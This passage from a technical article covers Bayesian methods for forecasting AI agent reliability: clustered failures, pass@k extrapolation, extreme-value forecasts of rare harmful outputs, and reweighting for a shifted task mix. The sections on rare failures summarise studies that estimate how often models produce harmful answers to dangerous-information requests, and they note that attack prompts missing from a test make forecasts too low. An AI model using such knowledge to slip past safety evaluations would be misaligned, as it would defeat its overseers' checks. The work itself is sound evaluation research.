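| 1 | 37.7% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 8.1% |

Clustering makes both a perfect run and a very bad run more likely. This helps an operator whose batch is worthless after one failure, but an operator with enough staff for three repairs a day will be short-staffed five times as often.

The standard deviation of the count rises from 0.97 to 1.58. If neighbouring tasks have a correlation of κ, tasks j places apart have a correlation of κ^j. Together, these correlations multiply the variance of the count by nearly (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) in a long run of tasks. Here κ is 0.47, so the multiplier approaches 2.8 as the run gets longer, and it is 2.63 for 20 tasks.

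### Why clustering can move a forecast either way

The same multiplier applies to the test. With this much clustering, the pass rate from 50 tests is about as precise as one from 18 independent tests. A forecaster who allows for clustering is therefore less certain about θ, but also expects a given number of failures to fall in fewer runs.

The agent that passed 48 of 50 tasks shows how the balance can tip. Suppose that its next 20 tasks follow directly on from the test, which ended with a pass. In Klotz's model, the chance of a perfect run then depends only on how often a pass is followed by a failure. The forecaster can give that chance a flat prior and apply the all-pass formula to the 47 test tasks that came straight after a pass:

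- If the two failures were next to each other, 46 of those 47 tasks passed, and the forecast is (47 × 48)/(67 × 68), or 0.495.
- If they were apart, 45 of the 47 passed, and the forecast is (46 × 47 × 48)/(66 × 67 × 68), or 0.345.

The ordinary forecast of 0.364 lies between the two. Two adjacent failures count as a single breakdown, which raises the forecast. If the failures are separate, the forecast falls slightly, because the first task and the two passes right after failures no longer count as evidence.

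The error from assuming independence also depends on the length of the run. If a session either works throughout or fails throughout, then passing 50 tests in one session counts as only one test. The rule of succession then gives a probability of 2/3 that the next session works, however many tasks it contains. Assuming independence would instead give 0.911 for a session of 5 tasks, 0.718 for 20 and 0.203 for 200, which is too optimistic for the two shorter sessions and far too pessimistic for the longest.

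### Conservative inference with doubts about independence

An assessor rarely knows λ. Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference so that the assessor only has to state the probability that outcomes are positively correlated. Their method gives a worst-case confidence that q is below a required bound.

In their earlier paper, Salako and Zhao considered three assessors of a reactor protection system. Each expected a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 on average and gave positive correlation a 5% chance. As tests without failures accumulated, conservative confidence that q was below 1 in 10,000 rose and then fell towards zero. Salako and Zhao proved that this decline eventually happens whenever the assessor gives positive correlation any probability above zero. Doubts about negative correlation made no visible difference, because a long record without failures is strong evidence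 against it.

Good results can undermine confidence in a system. A system that fails each test independently with probability 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests. A perfectly correlated system, which has a 10% chance of failing every test and otherwise fails none, has a 90% chance of passing them all. A clean record is therefore evidence for the much worse system, and more clean tests strengthen that evidence.

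In Salako and Zhao's 2023 paper, an assessor who assumes independence and sees 100,000 tests without a failure can be 99% confident that q is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor gives positive correlation a prior probability of just 0.35%, the 99% bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

Believing that the system may have no faults limits this pessimism. Confidence then keeps rising, but only to a ceiling of about P/(P + φ), where P is the prior probability that the system has no faults and φ is the prior probability that outcomes are positively correlated. With P = 0.7 and φ = 0.05, the ceiling is 93%, and reaching 99% requires a φ below about 0.7%. A few failures also limit the pessimism, because a record with both passes and failures rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests needed.

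These results are about q, the long-run failure rate, and don't apply directly to the next n tasks. A system whose outcomes are perfectly correlated and that has passed every test so far will also pass the next 20 if the run continues under the same conditions. It could fail if something resets those conditions, such as a new session or server. Salako and Zhao leave the effect of dependence on forecasts of failure-free operation to later work.

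The model is also too simple for many real causes of clustering. Each outcome depends directly only on the previous one, and the correlation stays the same throughout. The model therefore cannot represent an outage every Monday morning, a fault that someone repairs halfway through, or clustering that is stronger or weaker early in a session than late in it.

### The HIP-LLM memory experiment

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues designed their method, HIP-LLM, for tasks in fresh sessions. To examine how much it would matter if a model remembered earlier tasks, they asked one 300 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, in one continuous session. By the end, the retained conversation was about 201 kilobytes.

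The paper uses the size of this conversation to represent the strength of dependence and assumes that dependence increases linearly with size. It then applies its method to BoolQ with success probabilities of 0.915 for independent outcomes, and 0.940 and 0.945 for increasing dependence. The reliability estimates rose smoothly, and the paper concludes that its results are stable under realistic dependence.

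Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did not test dependence, though. Raising θ from 0.915 to 0.945 describes a model that has become better at the questions, with outcomes that are still independent given the new θ. Correlation can leave θ where it was and still change the forecast, as this comparison for 20 tasks shows:

| Assumption | Expected passes | All 20 pass |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.915, independent | 18.3 | 0.169 |
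| θ = 0.940, independent | 18.8 | 0.290 |
| θ = 0.945, independent | 18.9 | 0.323 |
| θ = 0.915, λ = 0.5 | 18.3 | 0.371 |

Clustering this strong would change the all-pass probability more than either of their adjustments, but it would not change the expected count. The experiment shows how sensitive the method is to an error in θ, but the claim of robustness to memory has no support.

The 300 answers in their original order could have provided a direct measurement of the dependence between outcomes. At a pass rate of 0.915, about 25 answers would be wrong. If outcomes were independent, about 2 of those errors would immediately follow another error, compared with about 12 if λ were 0.5. The paper suggests a better model for future work, in which a hidden state of the conversation changes over time and determines the chance of failure.

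### Checks that a tester can run

The same count works for any test if the tester recorded the order of the outcomes. With s failures in N tasks in random order, the expected number of failures that directly follow another failure is s(s − 1)/N. For 10 failures in 200 tasks, that is 0.45. Three or more would occur by chance only 0.7% of the time, so they would be good evidence of clustering. For other cases, the tester can shuffle the recorded outcomes 10,000 times and see how often a shuffled record has at least as many such failures as the real one. The length of the longest run of failures works equally well in place of the count.

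Checking whether failures cluster is only informative if the test has failures. If two of 50 tasks fail, the failures are adjacent by chance 4% of the time, so adjacent failures suggest that outcomes are correlated, but finding them apart is only weak evidence of independence. A test without failures is equally consistent with independent and perfectly correlated outcomes.

Comparing batches can reveal causes that last longer than a task or two. The tester runs the same number of randomly chosen tasks on each of several days, then divides the variance of the number of passes per day by m × θ × (1 − θ), where m is the number of tasks per day and θ is the overall pass rate. If outcomes are independent, the ratio should be near 1. In the clustered example above, batches of 20 would give about 2.6. With ten batches, a ratio above roughly 1.9 is unlikely to be due to chance. When failures are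 rare, shuffling tasks between batches gives a more exact threshold.

The batches have to differ in any condition that might affect results in use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. A tester who ran every batch on one set-up would miss this gap. Small batches could also hide it. For an agent that passes about 90% of tasks, with half of the batches run on each set-up, a 6-point gap raises the ratio to only 1.2 with 20 tasks per batch, but to 2.0 with 100.

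To find out whether memory matters, the tester can run the same tasks twice, once with a fresh session for each task and once in a single continuous session. A difference in the pass rate shows that memory changes θ, and more consecutive failures in the continuous session suggest that memory links the outcomes. Shuffling the tasks before each run keeps a hard stretch of tasks from looking like an effect of memory. A fresh session has to include a fresh environment, because a new conversation does not restore a damaged file. Zhuang and colleagues' recovery system saves matching checkpoints of the context and the environment for this reason.

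If the checks find dependence and the agent will do several tasks per session in use, testing each task in a fresh session would not reflect how it will work. The operator can instead count each whole session as one test. Suppose an agent does 50 separate sessions of 20 tasks, fails 50 of the 1,000 tasks and completes 29 sessions without a failure. Treating all the tasks as independent gives a probability of 0.355 that the next session is perfect. Counting sessions gives 30/52, or 0.577, and does not require a model of what happens inside a session. However, this reduces the sample from 1,000 to 50, so the 95% credible interval for the chance of a perfect session is wide, from about 0.44 to 0.71.

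## Forecasts for runs much longer than the test

An operator who has tested an agent on 50 tasks may want to give it 10,000. A run that long is in one respect easier to forecast than a short one, because luck averages out. The share of tasks that pass will be very close to θ, so nearly all the uncertainty in the forecast comes from uncertainty about θ. For the agent that passed 48 of 50 tasks, multiplying the 95% credible interval for θ by 10,000 gives a range of roughly 8,650 to 9,880 passes. This range is almost right, although the same shortcut was a mistake for 20 tasks.

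The chance that the system passes every task is much harder to forecast because it depends on how likely θ is to be extremely close to 1, and 50 tests provide very little evidence about that.

### How fast the chance of a perfect run falls

If the forecaster knows θ, the probability of passing all n tasks is θ^n, so each extra task multiplies it by θ. With θ = 0.96, the probability is 1.7% for 100 tasks and about 2 in 10^18 for 1,000.

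With a beta posterior, the chance of a perfect run declines far more slowly. When n is large, this chance, B(u+n, v)/B(u, v), is roughly proportional to n^(−v), where v = b + f. For the agent that passed 48 of 50, v is 3, and the chance is 3.7% for 100 tasks and about 1 in 9,300 for 1,000. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in n divides the chance by nearly 1,000.

The exponent comes from the shape of the posterior near θ = 1. The agent is likely to complete n tasks without failing only if its failure probability q is below about 1/n. Near zero, the posterior density of q is proportional to q^(v−1), so the probability that q is below 1/n is proportional to n^(−v). If the agent had no failures in the test, the exponent v equals b, which the forecaster chose before seeing any results.

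If the forecaster gives some probability to θ = 1, the forecast levels off at the posterior probability that the system never fails.

A test can be equally consistent with all three patterns. Suppose the agent passes 50 tasks out of 50, and compare three beliefs that a forecaster might have held beforehand:

| Belief before the test | Next 20 all pass | Next 100 | Next 1,000 | Next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
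| θ is exactly 0.986 | 76% | 25% | 1 in a million | practically 0 |
| θ follows Beta(50, 1) | 83% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 30% chance that the agent never fails, otherwise θ is 0.975 | 84% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

Each of these beliefs gave the agent a 50% chance of passing all 50 tests, so the clean record is no reason to prefer one over another. Their forecasts for 20 tasks are close, but for 1,000 tasks they range from one in a million to 60%, entirely because of what the forecaster assumed about θ near 1. Another 100 clean tests would count against a θ of exactly 0.986, but would hardly help distinguish the other two beliefs, which give that result probabilities of 50% and 63%.

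### Predicting pass@k for many attempts

The same difficulty arises with repeated attempts, except that success and failure trade places. An operator may have let the agent try each task ten times and want to know how many tasks it would solve at least once in 1,000 tries. That is pass@k for a k much larger than the number of runs in the test. If the success rates θᵢ follow Beta(α, β) across tasks, then, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*,

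pass@k = 1 − B(α, β+k)/B(α, β).

The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−α). The exponent α describes how many tasks have success rates close to zero, and it has the same role here as v had for a perfect run.

Roberts and colleagues warn against putting the average success rate into 1 − (1 − θ)^k instead, because this overestimates pass@k, sometimes by a lot. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.8, the average success rate is 20%, and the shortcut implies that 100 attempts solve practically every task. The correct figure is 66%, and even 10,000 attempts solve only 86%.

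To use the formula, a forecaster must estimate α and β from a small number of runs. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, do this by maximising the beta-binomial likelihood from the two-level model, and then calculate pass@k for the k they want. They allocate each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the problem with the fewest attempts. At large k, the model will almost certainly solve a problem whether its success rate is 25% or 75%, so further attempts to measure that rate would improve the forecast very little.

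Earlier researchers mostly computed pass@k for small k, plotted it on logarithmic scales and extended a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on such a plot all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and that some are much noisier than others. The fitted line often predicted pass rates above 100%. It can also follow the wrong trend. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.99/k + 0.01/k^0.1, because a few problems are far harder than the rest. Extending a line through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 gives about 1 problem in 7,600 unsolved after 10,000 attempts, when the true figure is 1 in 245.

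Some of the same researchers had previously tried a binned fit. They took each problem's raw share of successes as its success rate, sorted these rates into bins and fitted a beta distribution to the number of problems in each bin. A raw rate of zero may come from an impossible problem or from one that the model solves once in 50 attempts, and the binned fit treats both the same. This method put too much weight on success rates near zero and consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

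In a simulation with 64 problems, four attempts per problem on average and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical error at k = 1,000 was 17 percentage points for the binned method and 0.4 points for the beta-binomial fit. Directing attempts to the hardest problems reduced these errors to 5 and 0.2 points. But an even spread is a beta distribution, so 0.4 points is close to a best case for the beta-binomial fit. Kazdan and colleagues also tested the methods on real records of 10,000 attempts per problem in programming, mathematics and harmful requests. The beta-binomial method was again the most accurate, and for some models its squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

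The method's forecasts are too high when some problems are impossible, because under any beta distribution with positive parameters, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. If half the problems are impossible, the true value levels off at 50%, but a short test cannot distinguish impossible problems from hard ones. The paper therefore also tries a version that assigns some probability to θᵢ being exactly 0, the counterpart of a prior probability that a system never fails. Even 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to detect success rates much below 1 in 10,000, so nobody has checked these forecasts at the scale of a service that handles billions of requests.

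### A test on 57 mathematics problems

In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) tested a beta-prior forecast on newer models. They gave four models 24 attempts at each of 57 olympiad-level problems, with a limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt. For each model, they fitted a beta prior across the problems, updated it with the results on each problem, and forecast how often the model would succeed with up to eight times as many tokens. The forecast treats every further 200,000 tokens as a fresh attempt.

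They then ran the models with the larger budget, either as one long attempt or divided into two or four shorter ones. Three trials per problem made 171 in all. The typical error in the number of solved trials was:

| Model | One long attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.2 | 9.1 | not run |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 17.0 |

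The forecast was wrong for Claude Opus 4.8 because it treated a long attempt as a series of fresh starts, when the model often needed more time to work out an idea it already had. When Hasan and colleagues gave the model a short sketch of a solution, it completed a proof within the first 200,000 tokens in 113 of 171 runs, and within the full budget in 153. Including this measurement in the forecast reduced the error to 2.9 for one long attempt and 3.0 for two.

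Muse Spark 1.2 solved 27% of problems when its whole budget was 200,000 tokens. In the four-attempt trials, where each attempt had 400,000 tokens, it solved 35% within the first 200,000. The prompt stated the budget, which may have changed how the model worked. If so, its success probability in the test was different from its success probability in the four-attempt trials.

This experiment barely tests long extrapolation. The forecasters had 24 attempts per problem and predicted the equivalent of at most eight, so the shape of the beta distribution hardly mattered. A forecast from the raw counts without a prior did about equally well. The forecasting errors came from treating later work as independent attempts with an unchanged chance of success.

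### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A record of passes does not show how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each test query by measuring the probability that it produces a bad output. Two queries may both get harmless answers in the test, although one has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output and the other a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The method forecasts the highest such probability among n future queries:

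1. Measure the probability p of a bad output for each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of scores above a given value falls in a straight line once that value is high enough. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores behave this way, partly by analogy with how regularly a language model's errors shrink during training.

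On this line, −log p is multiplied by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 10^(−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10^(−4). In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. It should fall to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, which makes p about 0.2% and then 1.7%. A developer could therefore forecast the growing risk before seeing any bad outputs.

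Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when each of n queries is answered once. This is one minus the probability that all n outputs are acceptable. It can be high even if no single query is very risky, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

For their main experiment they generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all of them attempts to obtain dangerous information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 test queries and checked them on 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline they used a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The average error in the forecast of the highest p, in orders of magnitude, was:

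| Test queries | Future queries | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

The results for 90,000 queries are noisier because each topic had only 100,000 queries, enough for one future set of that size. With 100 test queries and 10,000 future ones, the extreme-value method was no better than the baseline. It gained much more than the baseline did from a larger test, probably because the ten highest scores out of 1,000 lie further into the tail than the ten highest out of 100.

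Overall, 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The extreme-value method did this 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

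These probabilities were mostly for one fixed harmful sentence. Calculating them takes little computation, but they leave out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed one half. All the models date from 2024, and the scores of current models may not follow a straight line as closely.

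### Later work on rare failures

Estimating a p of 1 in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of answers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied probabilities too small to sample, for small models and formally specified inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of harmful answers in general. They sample from a modified model that gives such answers more often, then correct for the difference. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another estimator and suggests using its results as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

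Testing only one answer per query can miss most of the risk. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model gave one answer to each, always choosing its most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what happens when the next user asks for the same thing in different words.

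They also forecast the worst case on new queries. If a share F of test queries has a p below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that threshold is 1 − F^n. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the other 70% accurately. This was a much easier task than Jones and colleagues' because the future set was little more than twice as large as the test set, and a random split would put rewordings of almost every request in both. The formula gives zero chance of exceeding the highest p in the test, so it cannot replace a fitted tail when n is much larger than the test.

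The fitted tail has problems of its own. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They trace such errors to three sources:

- **Noise in the top scores.** With ten scores and the usual way of estimating how rare each one is, noise pushes the forecast upwards on average. That may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.
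- **Curvature.** If the true tail bends away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low.
- **Missing kinds of query.** In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low.

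No fitting method can recover information about a kind of query missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model itself until a straight line predicts its worst scores. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error on new passwords about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. But they had to constrain the training. In an earlier run without the main safeguard, the forecast improved partly because the model became worse, and its highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

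### The assumption that test and deployment queries match

Jones and colleagues drew their test and future queries from the same distribution, so their results concern larger numbers of the same kind of query. They say they did not study what happens when the kind of query changes.

At large n, a tiny difference between the test and deployment queries can matter. Suppose that 1 deployment query in 100,000 is of a kind absent from the test distribution, and that each such query has a 50% chance of a bad output. The first 1,000 queries will probably include none of them, and the forecast will look accurate. A million queries will include about ten and produce about five bad outputs, however well the line fitted the test. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their highest values,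 if n is large enough. When they took the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest group and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past usage or a small trial release. They add that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that users may find new uses for it as its abilities grow.

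## Correcting for a deployment task mix that differs from the test

A test set rarely has the same mix of tasks as deployment, though Salako and Zhao note that statistical testing requires it. A test with a different mix can still support a forecast if the operator knows which kinds of task the system will face in deployment and in what proportions.

In an experiment by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, GPT-4o answered about 91% of BoolQ's yes/no questions correctly, but only 55% of the questions in RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions for high-school students. Its chance of answering the next five questions correctly depends heavily on the mix:

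| Share of RACE-H questions | Chance of passing one task | Next five all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.874 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.730 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.586 | 0.07 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same two sets. Raising the share of RACE-H questions from 10% to 90% lowers its chance only from 0.57 to 0.43, so the mix matters much less for a system that does about equally well on every kind of task.

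### Weighting the strata

The correction divides tasks into groups called strata, such as topics or difficulty levels. The test as a whole does not have to resemble deployment, but within each stratum the test tasks must still be like a random sample of the deployment tasks.

Suppose that the agent's 50 test tasks were 40 billing questions, all of which it passed, and 10 refunds, of which it passed 8. In deployment, half of its tasks will be refunds. Let θₕ be the success probability in stratum h and wₕ that stratum's share of deployment tasks. The forecast then takes six steps:

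1. Define the strata so that every task belongs to exactly one.
2. Find a posterior for each θₕ. With flat priors, these are Beta(41, 1) for billing questions and Beta(9, 3) for refunds.
3. Take the weights wₕ from the operational profile, here 0.5 and 0.5. If they are uncertain, describe them with a probability distribution.
4. Draw one value of each θₕ and, if necessary, one set of weights. Compute the weighted success probability p, the sum of wₕ × θₕ.
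5. Record p^n. To forecast the count as well, draw a number of passes from the binomial distribution with n tasks and probability p.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, say, 100,000 times. The average of p^n is the all-pass probability.

For the next 20 tasks, this gives an all-pass probability of 0.107 and an expected 17.3 passes. The forecast that ignored the change of mix gave 0.364 and 18.85. Raising the mean of p, 0.863, to the twentieth power would give an all-pass probability of only 0.053.

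Even if the mix had stayed at 80% billing questions and 20% refunds, the stratified forecast would be 0.285 instead of 0.364. This is mainly because each stratum has its own flat prior, which adds an imaginary failure. An operator with many strata should divide one prior among them, as in Rahrouh's example, or link them, as HIP-LLM does.

### Runs with a fixed number of tasks of each kind

The calculation assumes that each task is drawn at random from the mix, so a run of 20 might contain 7 refunds or 13. Some runs have a fixed composition, such as a monthly batch with exactly 10 of each. In that case, the value recorded in step 5 should be the product of θₕ^nₕ over the strata, where nₕ is the number of tasks from stratum h. For the agent, this lowers the all-pass probability from 0.107 to 0.100.

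A fixed composition never has a higher all-pass probability than a random draw from the same mix. If the θₕ are known, a random run succeeds with probability

(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂)^n,

and a run with exactly those shares succeeds with probability

(θ₁^w₁ × θ₂^w₂)^n.

The expressions in brackets are the weighted arithmetic and geometric means of the success probabilities, and the geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean. The two are equal only if every stratum has the same success probability. Since the inequality holds for any values of θₕ, it also holds after averaging over the posterior.

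Given GPT-4o's scores, the chance of a perfect run on ten questions is 0.031 if exactly five are from RACE-H, 0.086 if three are, and 0.011 if seven are. The last two average 0.049, so having two fewer RACE-H questions helps more than having two extra hurts. This is why the chance is higher, at 0.043, when each question has a 50% chance of being from RACE-H than when exactly five are.

The expected number of correct answers is 7.3 either way, but the variance is 1.65 when the run's composition is fixed and 1.97 when it is random. Fixing the composition makes the count easier to predict and a perfect run less likely.

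### When the weights are uncertain

Before release, an operator may know little about the mix of tasks in deployment. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) suggests using market research and records from similar software to estimate the mix roughly, but says it is difficult or impossible to know exactly until the product is on the market. For language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to OpenAI's data on how different groups use ChatGPT. An average over all users can still differ greatly from the mix at one company.

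Logs of real requests are better evidence of the task mix. If 20 of the last 40 requests were refunds, a flat prior gives the refund share a Beta(21, 21) posterior, and the simulation draws the share from it in step 4. With three or more strata, the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several shares that add up to 1, replaces the beta. The program must use the same set of weights for the whole run, just as it uses the same θ.

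For a given average mix, uncertainty about the weights raises the probability that the system passes every task. Suppose GPT-4o's next five questions will come from a mix with either 10% or 90% RACE-H questions, with equal probability. The chance that it answers all five correctly is the average of 0.51 and 0.07, or 0.29, compared with 0.21 for a mix known to be half and half. Very poor results also become more likely. Larger logs reduce this uncertainty if the share of RACE-H questions is constant but unknown, though not if it changes from week to week.

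An operator who can only give a range for the task mix can calculate the forecast at both ends. If RACE-H questions make up between 30% and 60% of the work, the chance of five correct answers is 0.33 at the low end and 0.16 at the high end. A gap that wide may justify collecting more logs before running more tests.

The weights also help decide what to test next. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a cycle in which testers model the risk, update the model when the environment changes, identify the strata where a change in the mix would matter most, and add tests there. For the agent, that would mean testing more refunds, because the forecast for half of its work is based on only ten results.

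### Importance weighting and the effective number of tests

Importance weighting corrects the test record itself instead of estimating each stratum separately. Each result gets a weight r, the probability of that kind of task in deployment divided by its probability in the test. Billing questions made up 80% of the agent's test and will make up 50% of its work, so each has a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Each refund has a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted pass rate is

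(40 × 0.625 + 8 × 2.5) / (40 × 0.625 + 10 × 2.5) = 0.90.

Unequal weights make this estimate less precise than the number of tests suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 50²/78.125, or 32. With strata, the same number comes from

1 / (w₁²/N₁ + w₂²/N₂),

where Nₕ is the number of tests in stratum h. Ten more refund tests would raise it from 32 to 53, and ten more billing tests only to 33. If refunds made up 90% of deployment, the existing 50 tests would be worth about 12.

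With 32 effective tests, a 90% pass rate and a flat prior, the basic model gives a probability of 0.126 that the system passes all of the next 20 tasks, fairly close to the stratified answer of 0.107. The shortcut is most useful when tasks don't fall into clear groups but the operator can estimate how much more common each test task is in deployment than in the test, for example with a classifier trained to distinguish test tasks from logged ones. A few very large weights can then dominate the result, and a small effective sample size is a sign of this.

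The effective sample size describes how precise an average is when success probabilities are similar across tasks. After a test with no failures, it can be badly misleading, because the system may fail only on one rare kind of task.

### A bound that protects rare kinds of task

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, address this problem for nuclear protection systems, which must respond to several kinds of incident. They use a test without failures to derive an upper confidence bound on the failure probability under a different mix of incidents, without using a prior.

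Let qₕ be the failure probability for kind h. The chance of a clean test is the product of (1 − qₕ)^Nₕ over all kinds, which is at most e raised to the power −Σ qₕNₕ. For 95% confidence, the method considers every combination of qₕ that would produce a clean test at least 5% of the time. All of these satisfy

Σ qₕNₕ ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3.

Within that limit, the worst combination puts all the failures in the kind with the fewest tests relative to its share of deployment. The bound on the overall failure probability is therefore about

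3 × the largest value of wₕ/Nₕ.

If the test and deployment mixes match, the bound reduces to 3/N. Otherwise, it is larger by a factor of S, the largest ratio of a task type's deployment share to its test share.

Their example has 3,000 clean tests of five kinds, only six of them of the rarest kind. The test mix supports a bound of about 1 in 1,000. They then suppose that any one kind could become more common by ten percentage points:

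| Tests | Worst-case 95% bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 3,000, no change in the mix | 0.0010 |
| 3,000, rarest kind rises from 0.2% to 10.2% | 0.040 |
| 300 extra tests of the rarest kind | about 0.0023 |
| 300 extra tests of every kind | 0.0010 |

In the second row, the simple formula gives 0.051, while the exact answer is 0.040. S is 51 in that row, so only 3,000/51, or about 59, of the tests are still relevant. An operator could reach the same number by keeping all six tests of the rarest kind and discarding others until the remaining tests matched the new mix. With 59 clean tests and a flat prior, the probability that the next 20 tasks all pass is about 0.75. Using all 3,000 would give 0.993.

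The effective sample size for the second row is 498, which would give a bound of 3/498, or 0.006, less than a sixth of the exact bound. Ehrenberger's older formula is equivalent to this calculation, and Bishop and Povyakalo reject it as not conservative. They report its result as 0.0021, apparently without the factor of ln 20, but their objection also holds for the correct value.

Protecting against a change in the task mix can take few extra tests if the rare kinds of task are known. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that giving each of 50 very rare kinds at least five tests adds no more than 250 tests to a programme of 4,600. An operator who knows only that no kind exceeds some maximum share of the work needs more extra tests. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 1%, an operator who knows the mix needs 300 tests without a failure. If there are five kinds and any of them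 could make up as much as 30% of the work, each kind needs 90 such tests, or 450 in all.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts an earlier bound according to how often each segment of a program's code runs. In some cases, this gives a bound that holds for any possible mix. A language model runs largely the same code for every request, so its operator has to define groups of tasks instead.

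### Discounting old or dissimilar evidence

Evidence from an earlier version, or from tasks that only resemble the deployment tasks, falls outside the strata but may still be informative. A common method multiplies its passes and failures by a discount d between 0 and 1 before adding them to the record. The posterior becomes

Beta(a + s + d × s₀, b + f + d × f₀),

where s₀ and f₀ are the old passes and failures. Setting d to 0 ignores the old record, and setting it to 1 treats the old tasks as if they were new.

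In the earlier example of 50 clean tests and 500 more from the previous version, the forecast for the next 20 tasks was 0.718 without the older tests and 0.965 with all of them. With a discount of 0.1, it is 101/121, or 0.835.

Discounting old evidence reduces its weight but does not make it more accurate. If the previous version had failed 50 of its 500 tasks, the same discount would add 45 passes and 5 failures, and the forecast would fall from 0.718 to 0.33, even though the new version has never failed. An operator who believes the update fixed the cause of those failures should give the old results much less weight, but an operator with no reason to believe this may be right to worry.

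When evidence goes out of date gradually, an operator can discount it by age. If the operator records 100 tasks a month and halves the weight of each result every month, the whole history never carries more weight than 200 new results. Logs of the task mix can also go out of date, sometimes faster than the results.

The discount is still a judgement, and a single pair of versions provides little evidence about its value. With records from several versions, the operator can estimate how much success probabilities vary between versions, the same way Littlewood and Wright modelled families of products. Bishop and Povyakalo use the two task mixes to calculate how many tests to discard, which requires no such judgement but assumes that the system has not changed.

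### HIP-LLM

HIP-LLM, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues released in November 2025, combines weighting with linked strata and a range of priors. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as Python and C++, and links only subdomains of the same domain. The method works as follows:

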